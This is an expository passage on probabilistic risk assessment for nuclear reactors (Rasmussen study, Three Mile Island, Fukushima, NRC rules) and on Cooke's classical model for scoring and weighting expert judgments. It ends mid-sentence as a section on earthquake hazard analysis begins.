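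The group split on whether the list of accidents was complete. Nobody had found a missing accident path that would double the estimated risk, and some members concluded that unknown paths could add at most a small multiple of that estimate. Others had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that accidents from all paths, known and unknown, were much rarer than the upper limit set by the operating record.

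After the review, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the commission had no plans to redo the study, mainly because Lewis's group thought a new one would not be much more useful.

### The commission withdraws its support

When the commission announced the study in a 1975 press release, it said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. On 18 January 1979, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk of an accident.

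In the same statement it supported wider use of PRA. The staff could use the method to compare designs or rank accident paths by importance, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any decision. This distinction makes sense because some errors affect similar designs in similar ways. If an analyst assumes every pump is twice as reliable as it really is, two designs with similar pumps may still come out in the right order. But leaving out fires distorts comparisons too, because it makes a plant with badly placed cables look better than it should.

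Five days later Lewis appeared with Udall and two other guests on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of public television's The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He said that the review did not make nuclear power less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not as clear about the safety" as before. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, answered that with so much uncertainty nobody could rule out that reactors were unsafe. Both were right, and neither point required a new risk estimate. Udall thought Rasmussen had tried to quantify things that can't be quantified.

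### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident went roughly as follows:

1. The pumps that normally supplied water to carry heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit failed, and the reactor shut down.
2. The backup pumps delivered no water, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure.
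3. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape.
4. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators misjudged what was happening and turned off pumps that the reactor needed.
5. The water level fell, and the fuel overheated and began to melt.

Nearly all the radioactivity at Three Mile Island stayed inside the containment. The accident was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, which Rasmussen's team had rated a greater risk than a huge pipe break. Six months before the accident, the reviewers had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this ranking. Wellock considers the study prophetic on this point and says that the accident restored its credibility.

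The team had ranked this kind of accident near the top of its list, which would have been enough to direct inspectors to it, but it had not predicted the accident in detail. It had studied a plant by a different manufacturer, with different steam generators, and had not mapped any sequence in which operators misread an instrument and switched off the pumps they needed.

The accident was also evidence against the study's central figure of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. If American plants had by then run for about 500 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 2.5% at the study's rate and 22% at a rate of one in 2,000. By Bayes' rule, exactly one melt in 500 reactor-years multiplies the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by about eight. A person who began with strong reasons for the lower rate could still keep it. But it is odd to treat the accident as a vindication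 of the study without also counting it against the central figure.

### How the method returned

After the accident, the commission and the industry tried to fill the gaps that the reviewers had found. Researchers at national laboratories developed methods for estimating the risks from earthquakes, fires and human error. German engineers did a similar study of the Biblis plant and got similar results. In 1985 the commission used PRAs that plant owners had paid for when it decided to let the Indian Point reactors near New York keep running.

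To use such figures in decisions, the commission also had to say how much risk it would accept. Under its 1986 safety goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living near a plant should be at most a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant at most a thousandth of the risk from all other causes. Other accidents were killing about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal amounts to about 5 in 10 million a year.

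Testing a plant directly against these goals requires modelling how the weather would spread radioactive material from each accident and how that would affect people downwind. Regulators therefore usually stop at an earlier stage and use the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. The usual target is 1 in 10,000. Meeting this target is simpler to check but gives less assurance than meeting the goals, because two plants with the same core damage frequency can have very different containments and surrounding populations.

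In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a new study of five American plants that drew on 15 more years of research and operating experience. According to Bartel, its results were similar to those of the 1975 study but showed the plants to be somewhat safer. The commission had formed a committee of American and foreign experts in June 1989 to review the new study's methods and conclusions.

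In 1979 the commission had called PRA's best-known result unreliable, but in 1995 it adopted a general policy that its staff should use PRA more in all regulatory matters, "to the extent supported by the state of the art". The policy also kept the older approach, which requires designers to provide several layers of protection against a fixed list of accidents, whatever the calculated odds.

### Deciding with a change in risk

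Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the commission issued in 1998, sets out how a plant owner can use PRA to justify a change to its licence. The owner calculates the core damage frequency with and without the change. The guide then applies rough limits to the increase:

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The commission will consider the change, unless the plant's total looks much higher than 1 in 10,000 |
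| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The commission will consider it if the owner can show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The commission will not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, rising to 10 in 100,000 while one of its emergency generators is out for repair. The owner wants permission to have the generator out for an extra seven days each year. This would raise the plant's yearly frequency by the difference between the two rates, 8 in 100,000, multiplied by 7/365. The increase is about 1.5 in a million, which puts the request in the middle row.

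Besides passing that test, the owner must show that the change meets the regulations (or request an exemption), preserves layers of protection and safety margins, and can be monitored afterwards. A separate limit applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactivity early.

The method focuses on differences, much as Lewis's group recommended, but its limits are absolute numbers. If the analyst has underestimated both rates in the example by a factor of ten, the true increase is 15 in a million, and the request belongs in the bottom row. Omitting a hazard can also make the increase look too small. If floods or storms often cut a plant's outside power, its generators matter more than a model that omits them would show. The other requirements are there partly to protect against such errors.

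### Learning from near misses

Core melts are too rare for a regulator to check its estimates by waiting for them. Lewis had suggested on television that an outside body examine minor reactor incidents, as investigators do in aviation. The review had also asked the commission to use event trees to analyse possible forerunners of serious accidents as they occurred. In 1979 the commission began a programme to do this, called accident sequence precursor analysis.

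An analyst assigns a probability of 1 to the failures that actually happened, then uses the event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. The commission counts an event as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

Rasmussen's team estimated that, once the Browns Ferry fire had started, the chance of a core melt was about 1 in 300. If a fire that bad happens once in 300 reactor-years, fires would melt a core once in 90,000 reactor-years, adding about a fifth to the study's estimated rate of core melts. But if the chance of a melt in such a fire were 1 in 30, fires alone would cause more than twice as many melts as the study had estimated from all other causes.

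The reviewers preferred not to endorse the 1 in 300 estimate or any alternative. They objected to how the team had treated the last four pressure valves, which failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. The team had assumed that the valves failed at random, after five and a half hours on average, and so had a 63% chance of failing sooner. The reviewers noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of petrol has about a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

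Precursors still give regulators much more to learn from than meltdowns do. If a plant has three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts, exactly two of them will fail together about 300 times as often as all three. Regulators can use these partial failures somewhat as astronomers use small asteroid impacts to estimate the rate of large ones. Partial failures help much less when a single event can disable every safeguard at once, because there may then be none to count.

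### Raju's test of the accident record

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Emergency power came on and staff followed procedures, but then a tsunami disabled the power and cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Critics soon complained that PRA's estimated accident rates were much lower than a simple count of accidents implied, and that PRA had failed to predict what happened at Fukushima.

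*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) examines the first complaint in the most detail. The paper grew out of a debate in India over buying foreign reactors. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission had called the chance of an accident there "1-in-infinity". The manufacturers estimated the core damage frequency at about 7 in 10 million for the French EPR and 5 in 10 million for the American AP1000, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for a Russian design.

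By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight reactors that suffered core damage: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and the three at Fukushima. That is one case of core damage per 1,906 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is six, or one per 2,541.

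The test asks how likely it is, given this record, that the true rate is as low as the estimates. Raju first assumes that accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ per reactor-year. Over T reactor-years the expected number is λT, and the probability of exactly n accidents is

(λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!

He starts by treating every rate λ up to some high limit as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the record. On assumptions that favour the industry, the probability that λ is 1 in 10 million or less is about 4 × 10^-24.

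That figure is so tiny partly because the starting assumption gives very low rates hardly any weight. But any reasonable starting assumption would lead to the same conclusion. If the true rate were one accident in 10 million reactor-years, we would expect about 0.0015 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, and the chance of six or more would be around 2 in 10^20.

Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three depends on the question. Raju says counting it once is incorrect, because all three reactors contributed to the total of reactor-years. That seems right for the average rate per reactor. But the formula assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three, so for the test it is safer to count Fukushima once, for a total of six.

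The test refutes the idea that the world's reactors have *on average* been as safe as the manufacturers' estimates. But the manufacturers were describing new designs, and no one has claimed that a French gas-cooled reactor of 1969 was equally safe. Raju replies that the results barely change if safety has improved exponentially over time or varies a good deal between regions. This makes the estimates hard to defend as part of a steady trend. A sudden large improvement in one design is still possible, but the evidence for it would have to come from the same kind of analysis that is in dispute.

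Raju also argues that the industry's demand for limits on its liability shows that it does not believe its own figures. This is weaker evidence, because a company might want protection from a loss big enough to bankrupt it even if it thought the loss was extremely unlikely.

### The regulator's reply

George Apostolakis, a commission member and PRA specialist, started a project in 2013 to answer the critics. He thought the first complaint rested on an oversimplified calculation and the second on a misunderstanding of what a PRA is. For the project, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a set of questions and answers. They stress that the plants the commission regulates are diverse and that it never bases its decisions on PRA results alone. They also put an uncertainty band around a worldwide estimate from the accident record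 and make a separate estimate for American plants.

The estimated accident rate depends heavily on whether the count covers the whole world or only the United States. On Raju's definition, the United States has had one core-damage accident at a commercial plant, in roughly 4,000 reactor-years by the time the reply appeared. The table gives a 90% band for the rate under each way of counting. If the true rate were at the low end of the band, there would be a 5% chance of seeing at least as many accidents as were observed, and if it were at the high end, there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer.

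| Record | Accidents | Simple rate per reactor-year | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| World to 2012, each Fukushima reactor counted | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 1,060 |
| World to 2012, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,290 |
| United States only | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 78,000 to 1 in 840 |

The 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 lies well outside both worldwide bands and well inside the American one. So do the commission's target of 1 in 10,000 and rates ten times worse than the target. The American record alone therefore can't show that PRA is wrong, and it provides little evidence that PRA is right.

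This is the reference-class problem again, and there are good reasons not to pool all the accidents. Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent had very different designs from American reactors, and owners have changed many plants since the early accidents. Fukushima is harder to exclude on those grounds because its boiling-water reactors were of an American design, from the same family as the Peach Bottom reactor that Rasmussen's team had studied. The better argument for excluding Fukushima is that few American plants face a comparable tsunami, but an analyst who relies on it needs a trustworthy estimate of the hazards at each American site.

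### What Fukushima tested

The second complaint, that nobody's PRA had contained the accident, is partly unfair. Such studies had treated the loss of all alternating-current power as an important accident since 1975, and the commission had made a rule about it in 1988. Lewis's group had listed tsunamis among the events that could disable several systems together. But a PRA could not by itself supply a sound estimate of how often a wave that high would reach the plant, which is a question for earth scientists.

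The criticism that still holds is about external hazards. A very small estimate for internal failures is of little use if the analyst knows little about floods and earthquakes, because the total risk can't be smaller than its largest part. If pipes and pumps cause core damage once in 10 million years and a flood does so once in 10,000, further work on the pumps hardly changes the total. Westinghouse had concluded that external events added little to the AP1000's risk. For a figure of 5 in 10 million per year to be right, all the floods, storms and earthquakes severe enough to cause core damage must together happen less than once in two million years. Few places have records that could support such a claim without a lot of theory.

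Fukushima also exposed a problem with analyzing reactors one at a time, as most PRAs had done. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju points out that if each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, exactly twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled twelve in one day. Reactors can also fail together. A calculation for a single reactor may assume that it can borrow power, equipment or staff from the one next door, but a flood can leave both needing help. Adding up the frequencies for each reactor still gives the right average number of meltdowns, but it doesn't show how often several reactors will melt down together, which matters for the size of the release and for the people trying to stop it.

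### New reactors without a record

By 2026 the commission had a new licensing rule, Part 53, for reactors of any technology, including designs that use gas, molten salt or liquid metal instead of water. Congress had called for such a rule in 2019 and wanted it to make more use of risk analysis.

These designs put regulators roughly back where they were in 1975. They have many years of experience with pumps and valves but little or none with the complete plant. A company would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show from operation alone, with 95% confidence, that a new design meets the target of 1 in 10,000. That is twice what all the world's commercial reactors had accumulated by 2012. Analysts will therefore have to get most of the estimate from a model. The record of the older reactors gives them reason to examine floods, earthquakes and shared causes most closely, and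 to distrust any total much below one in a million.

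## How Cooke's classical model scores and combines experts

Anyone who builds a risk model eventually runs out of data and has to ask experts, as Rasmussen's team did about valves in a serious accident. Nobody could check whether their answers were right, because the accidents had not happened. The same difficulty arises whenever people ask experts for a number, since they ask only when the true value isn't available.

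Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the late 1980s. It is a form of structured expert elicitation, a documented way of obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. The analyst asks each expert two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones that need answers but can't be looked up. Seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the true answers or soon will. The analyst then weights each expert's answers to the target questions by how well that expert did on the seed questions.

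This works only if seed questions exist. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, argue that they do whenever it makes sense to consult experts. Nobody would poll experts on the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or on the wishes of a god, because nobody has the relevant expertise. Experts are useful when a field has theories and measurements that bear on a question, but researchers can't measure the answer directly. For example, nobody tests how much of a poison kills a person, but toxicologists have figures for other species, and an analyst can turn such related measurements into seed questions. If the analyst can't find any, Cooke and Goossens recommend a more modest goal, such as describing the range of opinion in a field, which is also the aim of an American procedure for earthquake hazards.

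### What the experts do

A typical study goes like this:

1. The analyst tries the questions out on one expert, to find the ambiguous ones.
2. The panel meets, discusses the subject, learns how the scoring works and practises on about five seed questions.
3. The analyst interviews each expert separately, for half a day at most. For every quantity the expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.
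4. The analyst scores the answers to the seed questions, calculates the weights and combines the experts' answers to the target questions.

The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value falls below the 5% quantile, and the 50% and 95% quantiles work the same way. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. An expert might have answered 50, 250 and 900. The true number was 200, which lies between that expert's 5% and 50% quantiles.

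Panels have most often used about ten seed questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends at least 15 for panels with time to answer them.

### The accuracy score

The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If those probabilities are right, the true answers to many seed questions will fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions. Cooke tests the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are right, much as a statistician would test whether a die is fair.

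Let N be the number of seed questions, p_i the probability of each interval and s_i the share of true answers that fell in it. The relative entropy

I(s, p) = Σ s_i × ln(s_i / p_i)

is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. (An empty interval adds nothing to the sum.) If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how far counts stray from their expected values by luck. The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the p-value, the chance that someone whose probabilities were exactly right would match the seed answers at least this badly.

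Suppose the answers to ten seed questions fall 0, 5, 5 and 0 across an expert's four intervals. Then I(s, p) = 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.105, and multiplying by 2N, or 20, gives 2.1. A perfectly accurate expert would get a value at least that high 55% of the time, so the score is 0.55.

For a second expert, the ten answers fall 2, 3, 2 and 3 across the four intervals. This expert should have missed about one answer but missed five. The relative entropy is 0.531, the test statistic is 10.6, and the score is 0.014. The table adds two other cases.

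| Answers in each interval | What happened | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | The closest match possible with ten questions | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | The ranges caught every answer | 0.55 |
| 0, 1, 9, 0 | The ranges caught every answer, but the middle guesses were nearly always too low | 0.024 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | The ranges were much too narrow | 0.014 |

Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane show that the chi-square curve is a poor fit with ten questions. Better guesses can also lower the score. They describe two experts who give identical ranges, but one gets four of the middle values exactly right. An answer equal to the middle value counts as falling below it, so the expert with the better guesses scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83.

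According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, ten questions are enough to detect only large differences between experts. In practice the differences usually are large, with scores often varying by a factor of thousands within one panel, and most experts score poorly. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that about three-quarters of the 530 experts in later studies also scored below 0.05.

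Cooke uses the example of a coin to argue against scoring each answer separately and adding up the scores, as forecasting tournaments do. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same score for a toss whichever way it lands, so the total is the same after 100 heads in a row as after 50 heads and 50 tails. A test that compares the forecast frequency of heads with the observed frequency would show, after the 100 heads, that something was wrong with the forecasts or the coin.

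### The information score and the weights

An expert could get a good accuracy score with ranges too wide to be of any use, so the model also scores information, meaning how concentrated the expert's probabilities are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at both ends. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals. If interval i takes up a fraction r_i of the whole range, the information score for that question is

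Σ p_i × ln(p_i / r_i)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. Halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score.

An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their accuracy score is below a cutoff. Suppose the expert who scored 0.55 for accuracy also scored 0.55 for information, and the overconfident expert scored 0.014 for accuracy and 1.15 for information. The products are 0.30 and 0.016. The overconfident expert would get 5% of the weight with no cutoff, despite an information score about twice as high, and none with a cutoff of 0.05.

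Cooke describes three ways to set the cutoff. The analyst can try every possible value, treat each resulting combination as a virtual expert, score it on the seed questions and keep the best. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The analyst can also choose a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or one so low that every expert gets some weight. In theory, the cutoff also ensures that, with enough questions, experts can expect the most weight only if they state what they really believe.

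Clients are sometimes uneasy about giving zero weight to most of a panel they have paid for. Cooke and Goossens tell them that zero weight does not mean an expert was useless, because the other experts had already contributed the same knowledge. This is a fair description of an expert who broadly agrees with the others, but it fits less well for a lone dissenter who scored badly on the seed questions and happens to be right about the target question.

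Finally, the analyst combines the experts' distributions. If expert e has weight w_e and probability density f_e(x), the pooled density is

f(x) = Σ w_e × f_e(x)

so the pooled chance of exceeding any level is the weighted average of the experts' own chances. Averaging their quantiles instead is easier, and a common mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, where neither of them expected the answer to be. The pooled distribution covers both ranges.

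### Performance weights against equal weights

The obvious alternative is to give every expert the same weight, which costs less and offends nobody. Cooke and Goossens compared the two approaches in 45 studies completed by 2006. The panels had produced some 67,000 judgments, on subjects including reactor accidents, dikes, space debris and share options, and volcanologists on Montserrat had used the method during a long eruption. The analysts scored each combination on accuracy multiplied by information:

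- In 27 studies the performance-weighted combination beat both the equal-weighted one and the best single expert.
- In 15 it gave all its weight to the best expert, so those two were the same.
- Equal weights won once, and the best single expert won twice.

The seed questions can also show that a whole panel is unreliable. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts scored badly, and so did every combination of their answers. The analysts re-examined the questions and answers, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the poor scores to a small panel and bad luck.

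The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that these comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. Almost any method looks good on the data it was fitted to. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights without it and used them to predict its answer. Performance weights won in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

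In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reply that a test that removes one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. They imagine one expert who gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another who gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combination gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the combination always does worse than a 50% forecast. Colson and Cooke are right that the test is biased, but their example also shows how far a single observation can move the weights.

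They therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, scored the combination on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Across 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, performance weights did better in 26. If there were no real difference, the probability of a result that lopsided would be less than one in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

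On questions that had not been used to set the weights, the performance-weighted combinations had an average accuracy score of 0.43, and the equal-weighted ones 0.54. (A perfectly accurate source would average 0.5.) The performance-weighted combinations scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower, which is an advantage because they did not become badly overconfident. But someone who mainly wants to be sure that the range includes the worst plausible outcome could reasonably choose equal weights. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights if the combination's accuracy is acceptable.

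Further evidence supports the view that equal weights are nearly as good. Hanea and Nane compared the accuracy of the two combinations in 63 studies with at least ten seed questions. Performance weights were clearly more accurate in 51% of the studies and equal weights in 8%, while the remaining 41% were too close to call. The test favored performance weights, because they were scored on the same questions used to set them. The gap is also modest for single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle values gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling them properly, and performance weights reduced the error by only another 12% or so.

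Cooke is an author of much of this validation work, including a recent test of whether the results depend on his choice of accuracy score. That test, *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025), compared the chi-square score with four other measures on 49 studies. Performance weights were more accurate than equal weights on every measure except one, which fails to detect important biases. Other researchers have used the weights to combine answers from several language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), the weights gave the best overall balance but did not score best on every measure.

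### Seed questions with a shared cause

The accuracy score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but one cause can produce errors on many of them, just as one cause can make two pumps fail. Suppose the ten questions concern unemployment in ten regions of one country, and an unexpected recession raises all ten figures. Even a sensible expert's estimates will be too low for most of them. The formula counts these as separate errors, although they all result from failing to foresee the recession.

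In simulations, Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that dependence between seed questions can cause a test that should reject 5% of perfectly accurate experts to reject up to 68% of them. The simplest correction replaces the number of seed questions in the formula with a smaller, effective number. In three panels on social science, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

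If the ten questions in the earlier example were dependent enough to count as only five independent ones, the overconfident expert's score would rise from 0.014 to 0.15. That is above a cutoff of 0.05, so the expert would have some influence on the result. When Calleo assumed similar or milder dependence in 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

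### Whether skill on seed questions carries over

These comparisons don't cover the target questions, whose answers are usually still unknown. According to Hanea and Nane, one of the model's main assumptions is that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the targets. There are reasons to doubt that performance carries over like this in general. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that experts' scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict their scores in their own field. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

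Some critics suspect that the differences in experts' performance are mostly noise. An expert may have been tired that day, or unlucky in the choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each seed question among its members, so that every imaginary expert had a mixture of real experts' answers. This shuffling spreads the answers of any consistently good or bad expert across the panel. If the differences were only noise, the shuffled panels would look much like the real one.

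They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times for each of 49 panels. In 20 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Noise alone would produce that result in only two or three panels. They estimate that the differences might still be noise in about a fifth of the panels.

This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at answering seed questions, but it doesn't show that they stay better when the questions change. Testing that means waiting for the true answers to the target questions, which has occasionally been possible. In an early study for a Dutch property investor, the seed questions were about office rents in large cities and the target questions were about rents for the firm's own buildings, which the firm knew a year later. On all 31 questions together, the performance-weighted combination scored 0.82 for accuracy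 and the equal-weighted one 0.005, though at least 16 of those questions had also helped to set the weights.

The assumption that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions is easier to accept when the two sets of questions are similar. In a Dutch study of flood defences, analysts needed to know how far off predictions of water levels would be when the water was more than 3.5 metres above its baseline. They tested the experts on the same errors at around 2 metres, where there were measurements. The targets were more extreme than the seed questions but concerned the same water and the same prediction method.

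A study of space debris shows how the choice of seed questions can fail. Its questions were about the number of tracked fragments that had entered orbit in particular years. The experts didn't know the yearly numbers and assumed they were growing, but they varied almost randomly. The experts' scores were therefore a poor measure of their judgment about future debris.

### A panel on the ice sheets

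Seed questions that closely resemble the target are harder to find when the target has no modern precedent. Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and colleagues faced this problem in 2018, when they asked experts how much melting and collapsing ice sheets will add to sea level. They published the results in 2019. Scientists have measured the ice sheets closely for only a few decades and have never watched a large one collapse. The elicitation used 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on the best set of questions took more time than thinking them up.

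Weighting experts by performance seemed to help a great deal on the seed questions, but those same questions were used to set the weights. According to Cooke's figures, the performance-weighted combination scored 0.94 for accuracy and 0.93 for information, compared with 0.13 and 0.55 for the equal-weighted combination.

The weights were unstable when Cooke and colleagues set them with only 13 of the 16 questions, which can be chosen in 560 ways. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one version. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, so leaving out a different three questions could make the answer depend entirely on a different expert. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests can validate performance weighting as a method, but not the particular weights in one study.

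An earlier ice-sheet panel of ten experts was among the seven of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies in which equal weights did better on fresh questions. The two results suggest that anyone using such sea-level estimates should check how much they change with the weights, particularly where the experts disagree about a process none of them has seen. Neither result shows that the estimates were wrong.

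### Probabilities too small to score

An expert's 95% quantile is a value the expert gives a one-in-twenty chance of being exceeded. Many published probabilities of catastrophe are far smaller, and it is much harder to check whether anyone estimates such small probabilities well.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times. They forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each is graded by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95%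 chance of the better score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would need about a trillion.

The reasoning behind the first figure is short. Call the 1% floor ε.

1. The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events the better forecaster gains an average of roughly ε in log score. Averaged over all events, the gain is about ε², or one ten-thousandth.
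3. Individual scores vary a lot by luck, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of N scores therefore has a chance error of about √(0.1/N).
4. For that error to be well below ε², N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴, which is 10^8.

Much of this number comes from the design of the comparison. If both forecasters predicted the same events, their scores would be identical wherever they agreed, so the luck on those events would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every event also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A forecaster who kept giving 1% to one-in-a-million events would look wrong after about 300 of them, because if each really had a 1% chance, the chance that none happened would be only 5%.

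Researchers can in principle detect habitual exaggeration of small risks by collecting a few hundred comparable rare events and seeing how they turn out, but nobody can do this for human extinction. Most fields also can't make finer distinctions, because it would take about 300,000 events to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk.

Seed questions on ordinary quantities avoid part of this problem. Every answer tests the same stated probabilities, so ten questions are enough to expose an expert whose 90% ranges miss half the time. A tournament of yes-or-no questions about rare events would take longer to do this. But the test covers only the one-in-twenty tails, and it is weak even there. With ten questions, an accurate expert should expect an average of half an answer in each tail, whereas statisticians usually want at least one and preferably five. Testing a one-in-a-thousand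 tail to the same low standard would take 500 seed questions, and a one-in-a-million tail would take 500,000. An expert with an excellent accuracy score could therefore still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

The model also provides very little information about values above the 95% quantile. The expert gives no number for them, so the analyst spreads the last 5% evenly up to the end of the range. Suppose the panel's lowest 5% quantile is 0 and its highest 95% quantile is 100. With the usual 10% extension, the range ends at 110, and the pooled chance of anything higher is zero. If the analyst extends the range by 20% instead, the expert with the highest quantile has a 2.5% chance of a value above 110, even though that expert's answers are the same. Cooke designed the information score to be insensitive to the tails because experts' judgments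 constrain them poorly.

More flexible curves do not obviously solve this. Rongen and colleagues took studies in which experts had given five quantiles, removed two, and tried to recover them from the other three. Neither kind of curve they tested could do this reliably. This gives us little reason to trust such curves far beyond the last quantile an expert gave.

Cooke's original model includes a version for the probabilities of events, which would suit questions such as whether an ice sheet will collapse this century. Hanea and Nane say that few people have used it and that it needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores.

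A more practical approach is to express the small probability as a rate. Panels have estimated failure rates for cranes and underground gas pipelines. For pipelines, an expert can give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the number of failures per kilometre per year, and the analyst can test that expert on known failure rates for other pipes. A rate of one in a million is then no harder to score than a rent or a water level. But this method requires measured rates for similar things, and there are none for a process that nobody has observed.

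## Earthquake shaking beyond the historical record

Seismologists can measure how often small earthquakes happen and use that to estimate the rate of large ones, much as astronomers do with asteroid impacts. But an engineer designing a dam or a nuclear plant needs to know how often the ground at the site will shake hard enough to damage the structure, and most sites have no record of such shaking.

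In the 1960s seismologists often gave a single figure for the shaking a site might face, such as the "maximum credible" intensity. In *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (1968), the civil engineer Allin Cornell objected that such figures were poorly defined and didn't show how quickly the risk fell as the shaking grew stronger. He also thought seismologists probably gave more cautious figures for more important projects, although weighing safety against cost was the engineer's job. His method, later known as probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), gives the chance that shaking at the site exceeds each level in a year (the annual exceedance probability).

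### Adding up the possible earthquakes

The calculation has four steps:

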